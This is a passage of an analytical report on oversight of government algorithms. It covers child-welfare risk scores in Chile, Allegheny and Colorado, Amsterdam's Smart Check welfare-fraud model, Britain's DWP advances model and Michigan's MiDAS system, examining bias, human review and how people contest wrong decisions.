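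The other check would have been to test the score in communes without offices, since only 12 communes had one in 2019. The ministry could have scored children there from anonymous records, waited two years and counted the removals. When a flagged child stays at home in a commune with an office, the flag may be a false positive or the office's help may have prevented a removal. Testing the score where there was no office would have ruled out the second explanation. The chance to do this has almost gone, because 341 communes had an office by the end of 2025 and the remaining four had asked to wait until 2026, according to the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Informe Cuarto Trimestre 2025* (2026).

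### The instrument in the 2022 law

During the pilot, no specific law governed the offices or the score. The ministry relied on its general power to define targeting instruments for social programmes, which may explain why the tender and the consent form used the word "targeting" for a predictive model. Law 21.430, published in the government gazette in March 2022 (Diario Oficial, 2022), gave the offices a legal basis three years after the first one opened.

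Article 66(c) of the law requires local offices to detect risks to children early, using the targeting instrument regulated by Decree 8 of 2022 and taking into account risk and protective factors in the child, the family and their surroundings. Either a statistical model or a checklist that a social worker fills in would meet this description. The Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's March 2026 resolution on the information system, *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información*, repeats the duty but does not explain how the instrument calculates risk. The instrument probably continues the pilot, but it is unclear whether it still uses the LASSO model, uses a successor or has no predictive model.

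The resolution is much more precise about security. Staff must sign a confidentiality agreement every year, accounts close after 45 days without use, and the ministry must review the list of users at least every six months and watch for suspicious searches. It also provides for periodic audits or access to logs showing who consulted which data. These rules protect children from curious or careless officials, but none requires anyone to check whether the children the instrument ranks highest are the ones who need help. The resolution also puts the Undersecretariat for Social Assessment, which developed the instrument, in charge of administering, controlling and supervising the system.

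The offices have meanwhile gained more power. Slides from the Poder Judicial, Chile's judiciary, show that in formal protection proceedings an office can now refer a child to the specialised protection service. It can also report a family's non-compliance to a family court, which may issue a warning or order coercive measures. The slides do not suggest that a high score alone can open such proceedings. But the developers had accepted the model's weaker detection in richer homes on the grounds that a high score led only to an offer of voluntary help. If an office's first visit can now lead to formal proceedings, poorer families are more likely to face them because the model is better at identifying those families.

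## Can caseworkers catch a wrong score?

When critics object to a risk score, agencies often reply that a person makes the decision. Chile's ministry, for example, called its score one input among several. According to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrote that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions", and that because staff used this discretion, the county's tool had few if any unintended harms.

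This defence works only if staff notice wrong scores and act on what they notice. By 2021, 26 American states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Allegheny County and two counties in Colorado have let researchers examine how their child protection hotline staff use the scores.

### How Allegheny's hotline uses its score

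Allegheny's hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Since August 2016 its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which ran until November 2018.

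One model estimated the chance that each child in a report would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. A second model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The software converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score in the family. A report about three children produced six scores, so an error that raised any one of them could raise the displayed score.

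A caseworker took the call, searched the county's records, recommended whether to investigate, and only then ran the tool. A supervisor read the report with the score and made the decision. If any child's foster care score was 18 or more, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in". The supervisor could still close the case but had to document the reason. The law required an investigation for some calls, such as those alleging bodily injury or sexual abuse, whatever the score.

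### Seventeen months of wrong scores

From its launch until December 2017, the tool produced some wrong scores because database queries returned zero for certain facts. A family with three earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. Planting wrong scores in live cases would be unethical, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how trained staff respond to them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the correct data would have produced.

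The sample was 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its launch, but among cases whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also overrode many scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, they investigated almost 60% of cases, compared with about 30% of other cases with displayed scores in that range. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline staff had spotted real problems. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, staff investigated cases whose correct score was in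 the mandatory range about as often as when the displayed score was right.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen displayed as mandatory, and 57% of those it displayed as mandatory by mistake. A low score may be easier to doubt because the file can contain obvious evidence against it, such as a string of earlier reports. To reject a high score, a worker has to be confident that nothing is wrong, and in Allegheny a supervisor also had to explain the decision in writing.

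These corrections protected individual children but did not fix the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the screen had listed the facts behind each score. Staff might equally have trusted the list and stopped opening the files.

The workers in this study had learned to screen calls without a score, and new recruits may behave differently. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of the hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the agency introduced the tool. Senior workers were also far more likely to investigate at any given score, so they were not necessarily right when they departed from it. Staff turnover in child welfare is high, so an agency that relies on experienced workers to catch wrong scores could lose many of them within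 a few years.

### What overrides did to the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if Allegheny had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. The county supplied cleaner data after they had written their paper, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

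| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff kept the tool from widening the gap, but the gap was almost the same as before the tool was introduced. Part of the difference between the last two rows comes from the cut-off, since following the tool alone would have meant investigating 59% of these children, and staff investigated 47%. Even if the county had used a stricter cut-off and investigated only the mandatory cases, about 27% of the children, the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

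A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because one group may have greater need. Comparing accuracy is little help with these data. The original paper found that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it (51.0% to 46.5%), but with the cleaner data, staff using the tool were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). The researchers now draw no conclusion about which is better. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again, but an investigation can itself affect whether either happens.

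The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors, who explained why they disagreed with scores. Many thought the tool scored families with long records of public services too high and those who could pay for private therapists too low, the same imbalance that Chile's developers found in their model. One caseworker wanted to close a case with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and a visit would achieve nothing. Another wanted to investigate a mother accused of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, despite a very low score, because someone had made a similar report before. In a 2022 blog post on the study, the research lab GroupLens quotes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as having "nothing to do with what's going on today".

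Black families in the county tend to have longer public records, so discounting old records narrowed the racial gap. A supervisor told the researchers that nobody had aimed to narrow it.

### A trial that measured harm to children

The Allegheny studies show how staff treated scores, but they can't show whether children were safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025, updated February 2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. The developers of the Allegheny tool also built the tool that produced these scores.

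The researchers tracked the children's hospital visits using statewide records that neither the county nor the software had used. They built an index of harm from six kinds of visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, including those for injuries, drug exposure and avoidable emergencies. In the group with scores, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower, about a ninth of the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the one in the index about 5 times in 100, and one as large as the fall in injuries about 7 times in 100. Visits with a doctor's diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare to give a clear result.

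The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate at every level of the scale, rather than by investigating more families or concentrating on those with high scores. When a team had seen a score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when it had not. Children whose families were not investigated also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards if the team had seen a score.

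Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on the new allegation. The meeting notes fit this explanation, because teams with a score more often mentioned siblings and custody and distinguished recent events from old ones. The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases. But the researchers could not rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder to consider the family's past.

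They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the software, the children would probably have done no better than they did with the teams' choices, although the estimates are too imprecise to show which approach was better. If the county had relied on the software alone, it would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

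Among children with low scores, Black children were far more likely than others to face an investigation when the team did not see the score, and about equally likely when it did. This result is tentative because the trial included only about 170 Black children.

The trial is the strongest evidence that a score can help caseworkers protect children, but people with no connection to the tool need to repeat it. The developers supplied the scores and ran the random assignment, and the study belongs to a research programme that the lead developer helps to run. The trial also compared staff who had a reasonably good score with staff who had none, so it did not test whether staff would notice a bad score.

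### Staff who explain scores away

A second Colorado county had a less encouraging experience with a similar tool. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings recorded in Douglas County soon after it introduced the tool. The teams discussed 207 reports, some of them without a score. The researchers found that a score changed the decision on only two reports, both times towards investigating.

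Teams welcomed a score that matched their view and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one worker called "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they usually kept their decision and looked for a fault in the software. Some of their explanations were sound, for example that the score did not include the new allegation. Others were guesses, for example that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although this tool did not use criminal records.

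The study has no data on what happened to the children, so it can't show whether the teams were right to stick to their own judgment. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. If a team underestimates the danger to a child and the score is also too low, the score will only make the team more confident.

The timing of the score may explain some of the difference between the two counties. In the trial county, a worker read out the score after the team had heard the allegation but before it discussed what to do. In Douglas County, the team reached a view before seeing the score. Green cites experiments in which people used algorithms better when they made a preliminary decision first, but the Colorado results suggest the opposite. Allegheny's arrangement may be a good compromise, since the caseworker commits to a recommendation without the score and a different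 person makes the final decision with it.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that these policies have two flaws.

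People are bad at catching wrong scores. They tend to accept automated advice even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. When they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. For example, judges in several parts of the United States have rejected recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

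Promising human review also has a political flaw, because it makes a faulty system look safe and moves the blame from the managers who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm for assessing job seekers. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service said it was only a "second opinion".

The child protection studies weaken the claim that people can't catch wrong scores, since much of the support for that claim comes from laboratory experiments and from research in courts and policing. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many errors, and the Colorado trial was published after Green's paper. But the argument about blame would hold even if every reviewer were excellent. County managers decided to display the highest score in each family and to set the mandatory threshold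 at 18, and a caseworker answering the phone could change neither decision. If the managers cite the narrow racial gap as proof that the tool is fair, they are taking credit for their staff's work in counteracting the tool.

Caseworkers can reject a score, but only someone above them can withdraw the tool. Cheng and colleagues report that Illinois and Los Angeles County dropped privately built tools after short trials because the tools had high error rates and outsiders could not see how they worked. The Illinois tool was Rapid Safety Feedback, from the provider Eckerd Connects. An agency can withdraw a tool for its error rate only if someone counts the errors. Los Angeles County later took on a new model from the developers of Allegheny's tool, which suggests that it objected to the earlier product and not to scoring itself.

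Oregon had dropped its screening tool by June 2022. Grimon and Mills cite the state as an example of those holding back from such tools for fear that they reproduce bias. Their trial found no sign that scores made racial gaps worse, but it took place in a county where 92% of the population is white, so it would not have settled the question for Oregon.

Green instead proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned human review works, and get public approval.

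### What a reviewer needs

The studies suggest that such evidence should, above all, include information that the software lacks. In Allegheny and Colorado, staff had read or heard an allegation that was not part of the score. The designers of the trial county's tool left the allegation out partly for practical reasons, but also so that workers would know their own judgement was still necessary. A reviewer who sees only what the software used can do little more than repeat the calculation. For example, an Australian official who had only an employer's annual total could not have told a false Robodebt from a real one.

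The value of giving reasons for a score is less certain. When scores came without reasons, Dutch officials had to search whole files for anything wrong, and workers in Douglas County guessed at the reasons. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. A short list of facts that the reviewer can check is probably safer than a persuasive account of why the family is dangerous. If Allegheny's screen had displayed "earlier reports: 0" for a family with three reports on file, a worker could have seen the error at once. None of these studies tested such a list.

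Reviewers also need time, because people rely more on automated advice when they are under pressure. In Douglas County, a team spent 12 minutes on an average report, including three on the family's history and four and a half on the new allegation. At its peak, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. Spending 12 minutes on each would have kept more than 100 reviewers busy full time, not counting any calls to employers. An agency that introduces software to save on staff is unlikely to pay for this, and if it doesn't, the review will be a formality.

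How freely caseworkers can disagree with a score depends on what happens to them when they do. Workers in the trial county faced no consequences for ignoring the score. Allegheny's staff closed about a third of the cases displayed as mandatory, even though each closure needed a supervisor's approval. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a case "because of the score". The pressure to follow the score is greatest when it is high, because a worker who closes such a case will look negligent if the child is later hurt, while a needless investigation rarely damages anyone's career. An agency that wants honest disagreement should therefore ask for a written reason both for closing a high-scoring case and for investigating a low-scoring one, or for neither.

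Feedback is the condition these hotlines met least. When a team decides not to investigate, the family often never learns of the report, and the team hears of the child again only if someone makes another one. Workers therefore have little chance to learn which of their overrides were wise. Grimon and Mills could assess the overrides only because they obtained statewide hospital records. On a smaller scale, an agency could send each team a yearly summary of what happened to the children in cases where the team disagreed with the score.

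An agency could also test its reviewers directly by giving them closed cases with some of the scores altered, then counting how many of the too-high and too-low scores they caught. People may be more careful in an exercise than on a busy morning, so the result would be an upper limit. If staff missed most of the errors even then, the agency could no longer answer its critics by saying that a person decides. This test would be simpler than any review of an AI agent, which takes many actions in a case instead of displaying one number.

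## Can careful testing before launch make such a system fair and accurate?

Caseworkers will not catch every wrong score, so an agency may try to remove errors before it relies on a system. Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, tested it for bias and changed it. In 2023 the city ran the model on live applications, and then abandoned it.

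### Rotterdam's untested model

Rotterdam had taken far less care. The city used a model built by the consultancy Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk. According to *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model used hundreds of details about each person, including their address, mental health history and hobbies. Some details were a social worker's impressions. Seeming shy or speaking limited Dutch could count against a person, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023).

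Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups more often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED rebuilt the system to check this themselves, and found that it was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) explains that they obtained the model and its training data partly because officials accidentally sent them key information. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell told Lighthouse Reports (2023) that the model's predictions were essentially "random guessing".

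By then Rotterdam had stopped using the scores. It paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, a city policy adviser said in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of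 debt collection.

The model used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affected a score. The software sent any application with a score above 0.56 for further investigation.

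The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases, so the model could learn their prejudices, as Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned. The city conceded that staff had to use subjective judgement to label a case "investigation worthy". More than half of the training cases had that label, but in ordinary work caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

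### Experts approved and welfare recipients objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flag made sense, a second would investigate the application, and a third would make the decision. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the score too readily.

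The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's own figures are consistent with that estimate. If caseworkers flag 7% of people and fewer than half of the investigations find anything, at most 3.5% have a problem. In 2024, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* credited the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, which is accurate but incomplete, because the council had also called for the project to end.

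Deloitte and the data protection officials considered whether the city was building the model responsibly, while the council asked whether it should build one at all. The elected city council might have settled whether to build it, but its members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, when the model was nearly ready for use.

### The first test found bias against migrants

In May 2022 the city ran the model on almost a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

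The city tested its caseworkers too, which agencies rarely do. They leaned the other way, and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

These results depend on what "more often" means. Lighthouse Reports published several measures for the original model, which are rearranged here:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were right (precision) | 60.4% | 66.7% |
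| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A critic could point out that a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was 70% more likely than a Dutch one to face investigation, and a defender could correctly reply that the model's flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants. Both facts hold because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 60% of non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with about 47% of Dutch ones.

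### Why no score can satisfy every measure

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for welfare. 100 applications in group A and 200 in group B contain an error. In each group, a model correctly flags 80% of the applications with errors and wrongly flags 10% of those without.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 100 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
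| Precision | 47% | 67% |

The two groups have equal error rates, but a flag is much less reliable in group A. To make 67% of the flags in group A correct while still catching 80 errors, the model would have to cut its wrong flags there from 90 to 40. It would then wrongly flag 4.4% of the sound applications in group A and 10% of those in group B, so an honest applicant in group B would be more than twice as likely as one in group A to face a needless investigation.

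The reason is a simple identity:

*right flags ÷ wrong flags = (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × (applications with errors ÷ applications without)*

Precision depends partly on the base rate, so if two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, their precision must differ too. The exceptions, such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly, are of little practical use. A more accurate model can narrow the gaps in precision and in error rates together, though it cannot close both. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

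Someone therefore has to choose which measure to equalise, and they cannot do so using statistics alone. Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flags (the third row of the first table). It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden, and that no group should carry more of that burden than another. The city rejected precision because it thought precision was mainly about efficiency.

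The choice is defensible, partly because the base rates may be unreliable. If investigators had looked harder for faults in foreigners' applications, some of the difference between 47% and 60% would come from that extra scrutiny. A model with equal precision on those labels would repeat the investigators' bias.

### Correcting the training data

The designers tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which makes some records count for more than others. For example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were labelled worth investigating, compared with 40 of 100 Western ones. Counting each of the 60 as five-sixths of a record and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter gives the equivalent of 50 and 50. Doing the reverse for the Western applicants gives the same split. Characteristics common among migrants then no longer look suspicious merely because more migrants had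 the label.

This worked on the applications from the first test. Western and non-Western applicants now had nearly the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they now fared even worse by comparison. The city did not notice this because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

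Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected that reweighting by nationality might help migrants on average but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

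Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. It was no better than they were at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, that would be 80 men and about 98 women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model had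 wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about 4 times in 100.

The city would have needed roughly 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the first of these gaps. A pilot that large would expose four times as many people to a faulty model. Agencies can avoid this by doing most of the testing as Amsterdam did in 2022, when the scores affected no one, and keeping the live stage short.

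The city used the pilot to test whether the model was unbiased and whether it outperformed caseworkers. Nobody seems to have decided in advance how much bias would end the project. The team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

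The second test was enough reason to reject the model. A model that finds errors no better than staff do, and sends more people to investigators, has no benefit to weigh against its risks, whichever measure of fairness the city prefers. It is unclear, though, how well the pilot could compare the model with staff. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening.

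The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry was last edited in September 2025 but still contains the claims from before the pilot, including that the model can judge applications better than staff can.

### A British model that stayed in use

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also found disparities in a model, but kept using it. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first payment. Since 2021 a model has scored these requests for fraud risk and referred the riskiest to an employee, who decides whether to pay.

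The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) refused to tell Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in any detail how it would prevent its model from having unfair effects, according to *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity obtained an internal fairness analysis under freedom-of-information rules. The analysis showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

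DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a newer analysis published in July 2025, compares how often the model referred each group and how often staff then refused the request. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral.

| Group | Comparison group | Referrals, relative to comparison | Correct referrals, relative to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
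| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The nationality figures are a real example of the conflict described above. Precision is almost equal for British and foreign claimants, so the model is fair by that standard but not by Amsterdam's. Suppose the model refers 10 in every 1,000 requests from UK nationals, and half of these referrals are wrong. It would then refer about 23 in every 1,000 requests from foreign nationals, and about 12 of those referrals would be wrong, compared with 5 for UK nationals.

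The model is unfair to people aged 55 to 65 whichever measure is used. It refers them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals are correct just over half as often. With the same invented numbers, it would wrongly refer 20 in every 1,000 people in the older group and 5 in every 1,000 in the younger group.

The department found "minimal concerns" about discrimination and decided to keep the model running while retraining it. It argued that a person makes every decision, that a wrong referral typically delays payment by one day, and that the model finds fraud about three times as often as random selection. A day's delay matters to someone who has asked for an emergency advance, but it does far less harm than a long investigation.

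Parts of the department's method are better than the methods used in the Dutch cases. The department mixes the requests the model referred with a random sample of requests it considered low-risk, and staff do not know which are which. Their decisions therefore test the score more independently than those of the Dutch officials, who knew the model had singled out a claim. The random sample also shows how much fraud the model misses.

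Missing data is a bigger problem. British equality law protects nine characteristics, but the department could test only for age because too few of the referred claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. According to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026), Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a partial workaround, a method that looks for signs of bias without demographic data, and tries it on a profile that the Dutch student finance agency used until 2023. The method can suggest where to look, but other data is needed to establish whether the people affected share an ethnicity or a disability.

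The model was still in use in April 2026, according to Trendall. The department said that it had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused. It had blacked out details in 17 fields of the model's public transparency record, arguing that they could help fraudsters. In July the department's top official wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

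The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry in August. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted that the model does not use nationality, partly on the basis of classified material it could not describe. Smart Check did not use nationality either, but its first version was still biased against migrants.

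In October a member of Parliament asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The department gave no rates and replied that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The next month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to pick existing claims for review.

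The department calls a disparity ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25, and then examines the difference. It apparently has no rule for acting on the disparities it finds. A stopping rule would state what ratio, over how many cases, requires suspending the model, and who gives the order.

### What the tests required

Amsterdam's tests needed much more than the software:

| Test | Data | People |
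|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' bias | Whom they flagged, what investigators found, and each applicant's group | Statisticians, and managers willing to examine their own staff |
| Trial on past applications | Recent applications kept out of training, a separation that Salta's developers failed to maintain | Data scientists, and investigators to re-examine files |
| Live pilot | Outcomes by group, including for applications the model did not flag | Investigators, and an official with the power to stop |
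| Outside check | Code, and counts of right and wrong flags in each group | Analysts with no stake in the result |

Amsterdam found the bias against migrants without outside help, but Lighthouse Reports discovered the effect on parents. Independent scrutiny mattered more for problems the city had not thought to look for. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. This required trust, and it did not work perfectly because the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Other agencies could still copy the arrangement with few resources.

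### Two readings of Amsterdam

On one reading, the testing worked, because officials stopped the live model after it had processed fewer than 1,600 applications, while the Dutch tax authority used its childcare model for more than six years. The city spent about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on Deloitte, by its own rough estimate. If Smart Check had delivered the savings the city expected, it would have paid for itself in about three months, so the experiment was a reasonable risk.

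The other reading is that no amount of testing could have made the idea fair. De Zwart told Pulitzer Center that Amsterdam had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Hilde Weerts, who researches algorithmic fairness, says more generally in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that an agency can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

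A test on 1,600 applications is too small to reliably detect bias against groups such as young migrant mothers. Splitting applicants into two groups on each of gender, age, nationality, ethnic background and parenthood gives 32 combinations, with an average of 50 people in each. If the model wrongly flags one in ten, that is only five people per combination. If the pilot had gone well, the city could have said that it found no large bias between the groups it compared, but not that the model was fair.

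That limit is a reason for caution about good test results, but not about bad ones. Amsterdam's tests were good enough to show that Smart Check did not do its job. The Participation Council also objected to the city profiling poor people to catch a small minority, and the tests could not answer that objection. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

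Stopping the pilot also returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told Pulitzer Center that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

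## How does a person get a wrong automated decision corrected?

No test before launch catches every mistake, so some people will still receive wrong decisions. To contest a decision, a person needs to receive notice of it, the reasons for it, and the data behind it. An official who can change the decision must then consider the objection. Meanwhile, payments must continue or debt collection must wait, because a person without an income may not be able to wait months for a hearing.

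The US Constitution bars states from taking a person's property without due process, or a fair procedure. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency cuts off welfare payments. Yet Michigan's unemployment agency later accused about 50,000 people of fraud in under two years, mostly without a hearing.

### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that state auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

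*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS, a rule-based system, worked. The software compared employers' records with claimants' own reports and sent a questionnaire to people whose records did not match. Those who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and the others had 14. If they did not answer, the software recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when the person denied any intention to deceive. The rules could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

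Some mismatches were not mistakes. When employers reported wages by the quarter, the agency could average them over the weeks, producing the same false results as Robodebt. CSG, a consulting firm, had recommended this method for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible details.

Robodebt added a 10% penalty, while Michigan demanded the benefit back plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The agency charged Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty because she had not answered a questionnaire. If a person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds, after which the agency garnished wages. Carr reports that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

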